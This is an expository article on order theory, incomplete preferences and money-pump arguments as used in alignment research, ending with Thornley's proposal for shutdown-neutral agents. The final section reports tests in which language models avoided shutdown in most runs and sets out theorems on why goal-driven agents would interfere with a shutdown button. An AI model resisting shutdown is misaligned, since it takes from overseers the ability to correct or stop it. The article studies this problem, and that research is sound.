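# Order theory and lattices in AI alignment research

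## Orders, lattices, closure operators and Galois connections

Order theory is the branch of mathematics that studies ranking, including cases where some pairs have no ranking. Computer scientists use it heavily, for instance to compare how much information two computations have produced, or to give a meaning to programs that call themselves. AI alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, has applied it to preferences, reward functions, safety specifications, the concepts inside language models and reasoning under uncertainty. Some of these papers depend on a theorem about lattices, while others would keep all their results if the word "lattice" were removed. Telling them apart requires a few definitions. *Ordered Sets and Complete Lattices* (Priestley, 2002), a primer for computer scientists, covers most of them.

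### Preorders, partial orders and partitions

A *preorder* is a relation, read "at most as high as", that is reflexive (everything is at most as high as itself) and transitive (if a is at most as high as b, and b is at most as high as c, then a is at most as high as c). For example, if a device has four possible states, numbered 0 to 3, we can rank questions about its state by how much they reveal. Question A is at most as high as question B if an answer to B always settles A. "Is the number at least 2?" and "Is the number below 2?" are different questions, but they tie because answering either one settles the other.

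A *partial order* is a preorder without ties between different things. Any preorder becomes one if we treat tied things as a single thing. When we do this to questions about the device, each question reduces to a *partition*, a division of the states into non-overlapping parts. Two states are in the same part when the question has the same answer for both. Both questions above give the partition {01|23}, which separates low from high. "Is the number even?" gives {02|13}.

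One partition is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if it separates every pair of states that the other separates. For example, {0|1|23} is finer than {01|23}. The low/high and even/odd partitions are *incomparable*, meaning neither is finer than the other, because each separates a pair of states that the other groups together. A partial order with no incomparable pairs, such as the whole numbers ranked by size, is a *total order*.

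Different papers order partitions in opposite directions, so copying a formula from one to another can introduce an error. The more common convention treats the finer partition as the lesser one. Garrabrant (2021) deliberately reverses this in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, arguing that a finer partition makes more distinctions and so should count as greater. "Finer" and "coarser" mean the same under both conventions, so the text below uses those terms.

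### Lattices

A *lattice* is a partial order in which every two elements have a greatest lower bound (their *meet*) and a least upper bound (their *join*). The subsets of a set form a lattice under inclusion, with intersection as meet and union as join.

The fifteen partitions of {0, 1, 2, 3} form another lattice. Two of them are low/high, {01|23}, and even/odd, {02|13}. Their common refinement is the coarsest partition finer than both, and we find it by intersecting their parts. The only low even number is 0, the only low odd number is 1, and so on, so the result is {0|1|2|3}. Someone who knows both whether the number is low and whether it is even knows the state exactly. Their common coarsening is the finest partition coarser than both. It must keep 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, because low/high does, and 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, because even/odd does, so all four numbers end up in one part, {0123}.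 If one person knows only whether the number is low and another knows only whether it is even, the only questions about the state that each could answer alone are trivial. If finer counts as higher, the common refinement is the join and the common coarsening is the meet; under the opposite convention they swap.

Reasoning about partitions as if they were sets leads to errors, because partitions need not obey the distributive law. For sets, intersection distributes over union, so what A shares with B-or-C is what it shares with B together with what it shares with C. A third partition, {03|12}, which separates the outer numbers from the inner ones, shows how this fails for partitions. Low/high and even/odd jointly determine outer/inner, so their common refinement contains all the information in outer/inner. But outer/inner shares no information with either of them alone. Priestley recounts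 that in the early days of lattice theory people gave mistaken proofs that every lattice obeys the distributive law.

### Maps between orders

A *monotone map* is a function between ordered sets that preserves the order. Counting the parts of a partition is an example, because a finer partition never has fewer parts. Low/high and even/odd both have 2 parts, so the count ties two partitions that are incomparable. Any map from a partial order into the numbers will tie or rank incomparable elements in this way, so a score can preserve an order and still add comparisons that the order does not contain.

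A *closure operator* is a monotone map from an ordered set to itself that sends each element to one at least as large and changes nothing when applied a second time. For example, rounding up to a whole number is a closure operator on the real numbers.

A *Galois connection* is a pair of monotone maps running in opposite directions between two ordered sets P and Q. Write F for the map from P to Q and G for the map back. The condition is that, for every p in P and q in Q,

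F(p) ≤ q exactly when p ≤ G(q).

If P is the real numbers and Q the integers, F can round each real number up and G can map each integer to itself as a real number. Then F(p) is at most q exactly when p is at most q. Each map gives the best approximation in its target set. F(p) is the least q for which p ≤ G(q), and G(q) is the greatest p for which F(p) ≤ q, so each map determines the other.

Going across and back, from p to G(F(p)), is always a closure operator, and the proof is short.

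- It enlarges. F(p) ≤ F(p) is trivially true, and the condition turns it into p ≤ G(F(p)). The same move on the other side gives F(G(q)) ≤ q.
- It is monotone. If p ≤ p′, then p ≤ G(F(p′)) because p′ is, and the condition turns this into F(p) ≤ F(p′). A mirror-image argument covers G.
- A second trip adds nothing. Apply F to p ≤ G(F(p)) to get F(p) ≤ F(G(F(p))), and put q = F(p) into F(G(q)) ≤ q to get the reverse. The two sides are therefore equal, and applying G to both finishes the argument.

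The last step assumes that distinct elements never tie. In a preorder they can, so a second trip could give a different element that ties with the result of the first.

For the four-state device, let P consist of sets of links, where a link such as 0–1 records that two states look alike, and let Q consist of the partitions, this time with coarser partitions ranked higher. F turns a set of links into the finest partition that keeps linked states together, and G turns a partition into the set of all pairs it groups together. Given the links 0–1 and 1–2, F produces {012|3}, and G then returns 0–1, 1–2 and 0–2. Applying F and then G is the closure operator, which here adds the link implied by the first two. It also explains the common coarsening found earlier. When the links of low/high (0–1, 2–3) are pooled with those of even/odd (0–2, 1–3), the closure adds the missing links 0–3 and 1–2.

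Priestley notes that about half the literature uses this definition and half uses one in which both maps reverse the order. Order-reversing pairs arise between sets of objects and the attributes they share. Formal concept analysis, a method for extracting hierarchies from tables of data, starts from these pairs. Abstract interpretation, which checks a program by running a simplified version of it, usually uses order-preserving pairs.

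### Fixed points

A *fixed point* of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. A lattice is *complete* if every collection of its elements, including infinite collections and the empty one, has a meet and a join. Every finite lattice is complete. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, the best-known fixed-point theorem in order theory, states that a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski found a version for families of sets in 1927. Tarski gave the general form in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955) and showed that the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice.

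To prove that a least fixed point exists, call the map F and let m be the meet of the set S of all x with F(x) ≤ x. For each x in S, m ≤ x, so F(m) ≤ F(x) ≤ x. F(m) is therefore a lower bound of S, and since m is the greatest lower bound, F(m) ≤ m. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(m)) ≤ F(m), so F(m) is also in S and m ≤ F(m). Hence F(m) = m. Every fixed point is in S, so m is the least.

To compute one, suppose the device changes state at each tick, with 0 going to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 2. A display shows only whether the current state is low or high, and we want to know how much an observer who watches it forever can work out about the starting state. Let X be the partition that the observer could recover by watching from the next tick onwards. By watching from now, the observer recovers F(X), the common refinement of the low/high partition and the partition that groups states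 whose successors are in the same block of X. A finer X gives a finer F(X), so F is monotone. If finer partitions count as higher, the iteration starts from the coarsest partition.

| Step | Partition | What the observer has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0123} | nothing |
| 1 | {01\|23} | low or high now |
| 2 | {0\|1\|23} | a low start at 1 turns high at the next tick; a start at 0 does not |
| 3 | {0\|1\|23} | no change |

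The least fixed point is {0|1|23}. Taking the least one matters because the only other fixed point, {0|1|2|3}, separates 2 from 3. Observation cannot distinguish them, since the display stays on "high" forever from either start. Iteration from the bottom cannot reach {0|1|2|3}, because it starts below every fixed point and F is monotone, so every iterate stays at or below the least fixed point.

On a finite lattice this procedure always halts. On an infinite one the theorem still guarantees a fixed point, but its proof does not show how to reach it, and ordinary step-by-step iteration succeeds only under stronger assumptions about F. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, showed how to reach it by continuing the iteration past infinitely many steps. The theorem also requires the lattice to be complete. The map n ↦ n + 1 on the whole numbers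 is monotone and has no fixed point, and Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that every incomplete lattice has a monotone map with no fixed point.

Brouwer's theorem, the more famous result about fixed points, covers continuous functions from a closed, bounded, convex region of ordinary space to itself, and it makes no use of order. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the function 1 − x is continuous but reverses the order, so Brouwer's theorem applies and Knaster–Tarski does not. The fixed point is ½. A function that equals ¼ below ½ and ¾ from there on is order-preserving but has a jump, so only Knaster–Tarski applies, and it yields a least fixed point, ¼. A function that equals 1 below ½ and 0 from there on is neither continuous nor order-preserving, and it has no fixed point. Brouwer's theorem also gives no way to single out one fixed point when there are several.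 An alignment argument that invokes a fixed point may therefore not depend on order theory at all.

### What generality buys

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the search for a mathematical theory of agents), defines an optimising system as one whose trajectory, its course through successive states, goes up a given ordering of the states. A ball rolling downhill qualifies, though it has no mind or goal. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* gives two reasons for starting from an order rather than from numbers. Simpler definitions are easier to think about, and theorems with fewer premises apply to more systems, since a theorem applies to a real system only if its premises are true of that system. The definition likewise needs only the order of moments in time, so one argument covers both discrete and continuous time. Alex Altair, in *About this wiki*, presents such statements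 about optimisation as the group's opinion, in a field with little agreement.

The logic is sound, but weak premises usually support only weak conclusions, and Dovetail itself acknowledges the main limitation. An order can show that a trajectory is going up, but saying which of two trajectories optimises more strongly typically requires adding a probability measure or a utility function. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists "how far up the ordering" as a measure of strength available from order alone, although an order contains no distances. We can compare where two trajectories end if they start from the same state, but the order does not rank a climb from the worst state to the middle against a climb from the middle to the best.

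An ordering of states also may not settle which agent does better when outcomes depend on chance. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, written during the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects, compares two agents. The first reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise. The second reaches the second-best state 99 per cent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. If the four states score 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second agent has the higher expected score, 8.91 to 5.5. If they score 10, 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the same order, the first agent has the higher expected score, 5.5 to 1.98. The post considers Altair's earlier proposal to measure a state by how rarely some reference process would do at least as well, so that a one-in-eight result counts as three bits. This works, but choosing the agent with the highest expected score is ordinary reward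 maximisation, and the post expresses doubt that much of the purely ordinal idea remains.

Dovetail's ordering also requires any two different states to be comparable. This makes it a total order, so it does not cover systems whose preferences leave some options unranked.

### The removal test

The Knaster–Tarski theorem draws a strong conclusion from weak premises. Dovetail's definition also has weak premises, but so far its theorems are only hoped for. To tell such cases apart, we can ask which theorem, algorithm or measured result we would lose without the order theory. We call this the removal test and apply it to each result separately, since results in the same paper can fare differently. A proof that rebuilds the least fixed point under another name still depends on it, so rewording does not count as removal.

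Some results depend on an order-theoretic theorem. For the observer's partition, monotonicity and completeness guarantee that a coarsest stable partition exists and that iteration from the bottom will not pass it. In other cases the order itself is the finding. Checking four states is enough to show that low/high and even/odd are incomparable, but replacing the two partitions with scores would lose that fact. Sometimes only the vocabulary comes from order theory. This is currently true of Dovetail's definition, because "goes up the state ordering" could become "moves to better states", with "better" suitably defined, without losing any result. A theorem proved from the definition could change that.

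## Preferences that leave some options unranked

Expected utility theory describes an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and picks the option with the highest average. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) take this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The first is transitivity. The second, independence, requires that mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a preference unchanged. The third, continuity, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. The fourth, *completeness*, requires the agent to rank at least one of any two lotteries at least as high as the other, so no pair can be incomparable.

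### Gaps and indifference

An agent is indifferent between two options if it ranks each at least as high as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it ranks neither at least as high as the other. In both cases it may choose either option, so we cannot tell indifference from a preferential gap by observing a single choice.

A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has a gap, meaning that they leave the options unranked. Suppose someone has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and we add a dollar to the sea week. If they were indifferent and their preferences are transitive, they must now prefer the sea week, because with the dollar it is better than before, and before it tied with the mountains. If they still have no preference, they had a gap. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the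 axioms, makes this insensitivity to small changes part of the definition of a gap. Without that condition, we could relabel every tie in a complete ranking as a gap without changing the agent's behaviour.

Whether people have such gaps is hard to establish. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews experiments in which people's preferences changed with how the question was asked. In one, 48 per cent of 104 people chose a full clean-up of a polluted beach at $750,000 a year over a partial one at $250,000. Another 170 people named the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke treat this as evidence against completeness because they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same under irrelevant changes. But the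 experiment did not test the effect of slightly improving one option, so the result also fits people whose preferences are complete at each moment but unstable.

### A set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot fully represent preferences that leave some options unranked, because any two numerical scores can be compared. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) still used a single function. It assigns a higher expected value to one option than to another whenever the agent prefers the first, and equal values whenever the agent is indifferent, but it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. We therefore cannot recover the preferences from the function. In a correction published in 1964, Aumann reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version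 of an assumption that plays the role of continuity.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, recovered the preferences in full by using a set U of utility functions. For all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as preferred as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the average of u under p. They proved that a preorder on lotteries has such a representation if and only if it satisfies independence and a mild strengthening of continuity, provided that the possible prizes form a compact metric space (any finite set of prizes qualifies). The set is not quite unique. We can rescale a function by a positive factor, add a constant to it, or include weighted sums of functions already in the set, and the preferences stay the same. Dubra and colleagues showed that, up to taking limits, these are the only changes that make no difference.

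For the holidays, let one function score swimming and the other walking, with each dollar adding one point to both.

| Option | Swimming | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 5 | 2 |
| Sea + $1 | 6 | 3 |
| Mountains | 2 | 5 |
| Mountains + $1 | 3 | 6 |

The agent prefers sea + $1 to sea because both functions score it higher. It has a gap between sea and mountains. Adding one or two dollars to the sea week doesn't close the gap, but adding three does, because sea + $3 scores 8 and 5, which beats the mountains on swimming and equals them on walking. Averaging the two columns gives a function of Aumann's kind. It scores sea and mountains at 3.5 each, which replaces the gap with a tie that one extra dollar would break.

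### The money pump

The usual argument for completeness is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the agent starts with sea + $1. A trader offers to exchange this for the mountains, and then the mountains for the sea week without the dollar. These swaps would take the agent's scores from (6, 3) to (2, 5) to (5, 2). The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and end up with its original holiday and one dollar less.

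However, nothing forces the agent to make both swaps. It may decline the first offer or stop at the mountains, in which case the trader has only exchanged one holiday for another. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone and uses it to derive a rule of caution. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by then sea + $1 is out of reach and the agent has a gap between the remaining options. The first swap is therefore a mistake, even for an agent that would have stopped at the mountains, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later. In general, an agent should not give up X for a choice between Y and a worse version of X unless it prefers Y to X.

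Caution defeats the two-step pump, but it makes the agent vulnerable to a longer one. The agent now holds sea + $2 and knows what is coming:

1. Pay a dollar and leave with sea + $1, or go on.
2. Take sea with no money, or go on.
3. Take mountains + $1, or go on.
4. Take mountains with no money, or keep sea + $2.

At step 4 the agent may choose either option. Continuing at step 3 therefore risks mountains with no money and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to mountains + $1, so a cautious agent takes mountains + $1. Step 2 then becomes a choice between sea with no money and mountains + $1, and the agent may again choose either. Continuing at step 1 therefore risks sea with no money and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to sea + $1. The cautious agent pays the dollar, although it could have kept sea + $2 by declining every offer.

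Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires completeness. This conclusion also depends on the premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force a mistake in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter how rarely an agent meets traders who would force the mistake. Completeness doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of all possible options. The agent only needs a way to rank options when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the sums.

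The weakest premise is that only the options still available affect what it is rational to choose. An agent that considers the offers it has declined escapes the pump. After declining mountains + $1 at step 3, it refuses plain mountains at step 4 and keeps sea + $2, so it has no reason to pay at step 1. Gustafsson considers agents that stick to a plan in this way and objects that by step 4 the better mountain offer is gone, so the agent no longer has a reason to refuse the worse one. This objection may show that rationality does not require an agent to consider past offers, but not that an agent that does so will lose money.

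### Vetoes, contracts and missing theorems

Alignment researchers took up the question because of a common argument that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, since any other system would waste resources. In 2019 one of them, John Wentworth, offered incomplete preferences as a counterexample. Wentworth's agent will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, yet nobody can drain it of money. Wentworth modelled it as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over changes.

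Markets behave similarly. A market can sell five shares for $5,000 out of many different traders' holdings, and its response to the next offer may depend on whose shares it sold, even though its total portfolio is the same. In order theory, every partial order on a finite set consists of the rankings that some collection of total orders agree on. The smallest number of total orders needed is called the partial order's dimension, and it is also the size of the smallest committee that would have those preferences. The preferences in the holiday example have dimension two.

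The veto determines what the agent does only when it already has a pizza. Wentworth accepted that what the agent picks when it has none depends on its internal structure, which its preferences don't describe.

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell turned against the committee model. They argued that subagents would gain by making binding bargains with one another, and that an agent with incomplete preferences would therefore use contracts or self-modification to make its preferences complete. The holiday scores illustrate such a bargain. Suppose a coin toss decides the agent's situation. On heads it holds the sea week and can swap it for mountains + $1. On tails it holds the mountain week and can swap it for sea + $1. In each case, one of the subagents would veto the swap. Before the toss, however, the expected scores are as follows.

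| Plan | Swimming | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Swap on heads only (always mountains) | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Swap on tails only (always sea) | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Refusing both swaps gives an even chance of sea or mountains. Accepting both gives the same even chance plus a dollar, so both subagents want to commit to accepting. Wentworth and Lorell are right that a committee that vetoes each swap as it comes up does worse than it could. The bargain ends the agent's habit of keeping what it has, but it does not complete the agent's preferences, since the last three plans in the table remain incomparable.

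The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the prediction in 2023, arguing that the "coherence theorems" alignment researchers cited for it do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Under the complete class theorem, only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated policies, but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances. Money pumps do bear on completeness, but they rest on disputable premises, so their conclusions are not theorems.

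Thornley also proposed a policy that defeats the pumps, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has transitive preferences and knows the trades in advance can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew its later options would not have turned A down. Gustafsson's objection to plan-followers has little force here because it concerns what rationality requires, while the alignment argument is about what capable systems will do. A designer can build an agent that remembers what it declined whether or not rationality requires it.

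### Petersen's choice rule

Sami Petersen turned this idea into a general rule, *dynamic strong maximality*, and proved theorems about it. The rule builds on a way of choosing from a fixed menu, strong maximality, which removes every option that is worse than some other option and then everything the agent ranks as equal to a removed option. In a sequence of choices the agent compares whole plans, and a plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

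- it is strongly maximal among the plans still open;
- no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier, when more plans were open.

In the two-step money pump, the possible results at the start are sea + $1, mountains and plain sea. The agent prefers sea + $1 to plain sea, so only sea + $1 and mountains are acceptable. If the agent swaps for the mountains, mountains and plain sea both meet the first condition, because the agent has a gap between them. But mountains was acceptable at the start and plain sea was not, so the second condition removes plain sea. The agent therefore ends up with sea + $1 or the mountains, and never with the loss. In the four-step pump, the same reasoning leaves sea + $2 and mountains + $1.

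Petersen's central theorems show that the rule is consistent over time. When the agent knows the whole tree of choices, a plan that is permissible now stays permissible as the agent carries it out, and anything permissible later was permissible at the start. The agent therefore ends only at outcomes that no other available outcome beats. With chance events in the tree, the result holds for an agent that re-plans at each step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices by working backwards from the end does not need that condition. Strong maximality alone does not make such an agent consistent, but adding the look back at earlier options does.

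The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that no chain of "at least as preferred" comparisons leads back to its starting point through a strict preference. The second assumption is weaker than full transitivity. The theorems refute the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid a sure loss, but not Wentworth and Lorell's other claim, that an agent with incomplete preferences will end up acting as though they were complete.

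### Does the rule complete the preferences?

Wentworth objected that the agent somehow settles on one of the permissible plans at the start, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that this confuses what an agent does with what it must do. If a hungry and thirsty mule sets off for the water rather than the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way. Choosing one plan does not shrink the set of permissible plans.

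The coin-toss plans support both Wentworth and Petersen. An agent that always takes the mountains acts as if it gave walking four-fifths of the weight and swimming one-fifth. With those weights, always taking the mountains scores 4.9, accepting both swaps scores 4.5, and always taking the sea scores 3.1. Equal weights favour accepting both swaps. More generally, if there are finitely many plans and utility functions, and the agent can choose between plans at random, every unbeaten plan maximises some weighted average of the functions. Wentworth is therefore right that picking a plan amounts to picking weights. But no single choice of weights makes all three permissible plans equally good, so no complete ranking of this kind permits all three, as Petersen's rule does.

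Which of these matters depends on what the gap is for. The dispute began with Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. For that purpose, Wentworth wanted an agent that refuses to pay to cross a gap in either direction. Petersen's rule allows such payments, since it lets an agent give up sea + $1 for the mountains. It can even require the agent to cross a gap. Suppose the agent holds the plain sea week and knows that it can swap it for the mountains and then swap the mountains for sea + $1. Keeping the plain sea week is now worse than a result it can reach, so it must make the first swap, despite its gap between sea and mountains. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone does not secure the behaviour Wentworth wanted, and that Thornley's proposal has to add further requirements.

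Surprises create a different problem. Suppose the agent has turned down sea + $1 for the mountains and then receives an unexpected offer of the plain sea week. Under an extended version of the rule, which compares new options with everything previously available, it must refuse. The agent will therefore reliably choose the mountains over the plain sea week, although its preferences leave the two unranked. Petersen calls this effect *trammelling* and proves limits on it. No trammelling occurs if the surprise adds no new outcomes. If it does add some, the agent can still freely choose the best outcome in each *comparability class*, a group of outcomes that it can rank against one another but not against anything outside the group.

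That limit applies to fewer agents than it appears to. Outcomes divide into such classes only if comparability is transitive, and in the holiday example it is not. The agent can compare sea with sea + $3, and sea + $3 with mountains, but not sea with mountains. The same is true of any agent that can't rank two outcomes but could if a large enough payment were added to one of them. The theorem fits agents whose unranked outcomes stay unranked whatever the payment, such as an agent that compares outcomes only within fixed categories.

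### What the partial order changes

Applied to behaviour, the removal test is whether an agent with complete preferences could do everything that an agent with gaps in its preferences does. Petersen gives two menus where it could not. From sea, sea + $1 and mountains, the agent with gaps takes mountains. From sea + $1, mountains and mountains + $1, it takes sea + $1. Neither choice goes against its preferences. An agent with complete, transitive preferences that made these choices would rank mountains at least as high as sea + $1, and sea + $1 at least as high as mountains + $1. It would therefore rank mountains at least as high as mountains + $1, which contradicts preferring more money.

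The pattern disappears, however, if the agent foresees both menus. If it will keep one holiday from each, choosing mountains and sea + $1 leaves it a dollar worse off than choosing sea + $1 and mountains + $1. If a coin will decide which menu it faces, the first pair of choices has lower expected scores than the second on both swimming and walking. Petersen's rule excludes the pattern in both cases. Gaps in a ranking can therefore produce behaviour that no complete ranking would, but only across choices the agent did not plan together. If the agent fully foresees a single problem and can randomise within it, some set of weights would reproduce whatever it does.

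This supports critics' practical objection that if an agent with complete preferences could behave in the same way, a designer might as well build that simpler agent. The objection holds if the designer wants only one acceptable plan, but not if the designer intends to add a further rule for choosing among the permissible plans, because the partial order determines which plans that rule can choose from. In the coin-toss case, the partial order leaves three plans, while equal weights would leave only one.

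The representation theorem of Dubra and colleagues also depends on the partial order, since a single utility function would rank every pair of options, including those the preferences leave unranked. Its proof uses convex geometry and does not use meets, joins or fixed points.

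## Training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it stays on.

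Some language models have already avoided shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, so confusion may account for much of it, whereas Thornley's theorems are about agents that are not confused.

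### Where completeness enters

In Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If its preference goes the other way, it will reliably try to cause the press. The theorem assumes that the agent:

- has transitive preferences;
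- does not change its preference between two options when other options appear;
- likes higher chances of better results;
- does not mind shifts of probability between results it is indifferent between;
- plans by working backwards from its later choices;
- does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

The theorem does not assume completeness, and an agent with no preference between the two results escapes it. Completeness removes this escape, as Thornley showed in *The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose that a money-making agent prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to one that earns $1, and that in a third, short trajectory someone presses the button earlier. If the agent has no preference between the short trajectory and the long $1 one, completeness means that it ranks them equally, so it must prefer the long $2 trajectory to the short one. If it instead ranks the short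 trajectory equally with the long $2 one, it must prefer the short one to the long $1 one. Even if we add long trajectories that earn $3, $4 and so on, the agent can rank the short one equally with at most one of them. A competent agent with complete preferences will therefore nearly always have a preference about when shutdown comes, and so a reason to interfere with the button.

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but disputes its importance, because nobody has asked the agent in the theorem to shut down. A request would be evidence that continuing will do harm. An agent that cares what people want would also care whether it had defied them, contrary to the last assumption on the list. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that catastrophe is likely without a further argument that agents will lack this concern. But Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard in case training gives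 agents the wrong goals, and those agents are the most likely to lack this concern.

### Gaps between different lengths

Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. It has a preferential gap between any two trajectories in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time, counting "never" as a length. The agent can then rank the long trajectories by money without ranking the short one against any of them.

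The resulting partial order has a separate ranking for each length, with no comparisons between trajectories of different lengths. If there are finitely many trajectories, a committee of two could hold these preferences. Both members would rank trajectories of the same length by money, but one would rank every longer trajectory above every shorter one and the other would do the reverse.

Three extra dollars were enough to close the gap between the sea and mountain holidays. If an agent is to have no preference about when it is shut down, no payment, however large, can be enough to close the gap between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size and suggests testing this by experiment.

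Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose it, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. A small improvement to one option can reveal a preferential gap. The agent has one if it chooses at random between a short and a long trajectory that each pay $1, still does so when the long one pays $2, and reliably chooses a long trajectory that pays $2 over a long one that pays $1. This inference assumes that the agent's choice between two trajectories doesn't depend on the environment that offers them.

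### From gaps to neutrality

In practice, an agent usually chooses between lotteries over trajectories, because shutdown may come early or late whatever the agent does. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because allowing and resisting shutdown are same-length lotteries for any competent agent. If an agent gave some length zero probability and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could make it consider that length possible again. A competent agent avoids this by giving every length some probability under every action. POST therefore lets it prefer one action to the other, and the following argument shows which one it will prefer.

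1. Given three further conditions, one of which is that preferences never run in a circle, POST extends to lotteries. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several results will not pay to shift probability between them. If you have no favourite among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel, you will not bribe the seller to bias the spin.
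3. We can split any lottery into parts, one for each length. By step 1 the agent lacks a preference between the parts, so by step 2 it will not pay to make some lengths more likely than others.

Thornley calls the result *Neutrality*. The agent reliably chooses one lottery over another if the first is at least as good given every length and better given at least one. The table gives three of Thornley's examples, with amounts in dollars.

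| Choice | Action | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.20 |
| 1 | Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.80 |
| 2 | Take a quick profit | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | Invest | 0 | 3 | 1% | 2.97 |
| 3 | Work | 1 | 101 | 1% | 100.00 |
| 3 | Steal | 2 | 102 | 99% | 3.00 |

In choice 1, resisting costs a dollar and makes late shutdown much more likely. An agent that maximised expected money would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that leaves it a dollar better off whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley argues that nearly all resistance has this form, since it uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.

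Neutrality does not settle choice 2, where the quick profit is better if shutdown is early and investing is better if it is late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. Write X_l for what lottery X yields given length l, and u_l for the agent's utility function over results of that length. When X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

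Σ_l u_l(X_l) > Σ_l u_l(Y_l).

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action, but Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out. With utility in dollars, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick profit scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

The sum makes sense only if utilities at different lengths share a scale. To fix the scale, Thornley uses an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries, each with equal chances of early and late shutdown. One lottery pays an extra dollar if shutdown is early, and the other pays it if shutdown is late. Because the agent is indifferent between them, the extra dollar adds the same utility at both lengths.

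The proof also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence. Choice 2 shows how the proof works. Investing has early and late totals of (0, 3), and the quick profit has (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.5). It is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.3), because moving 1.2 from one length to the other leaves the sum unchanged. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.2, 1.3) to (1, 1). By transitivity, the agent therefore prefers investing to the quick profit. The same argument works whenever one lottery has the larger sum.

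A designer can change the scales to make the agent act as if it assigned any fixed set of probabilities to the lengths. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at each moment. Such a person would still save for the future but would not bother to resist death.

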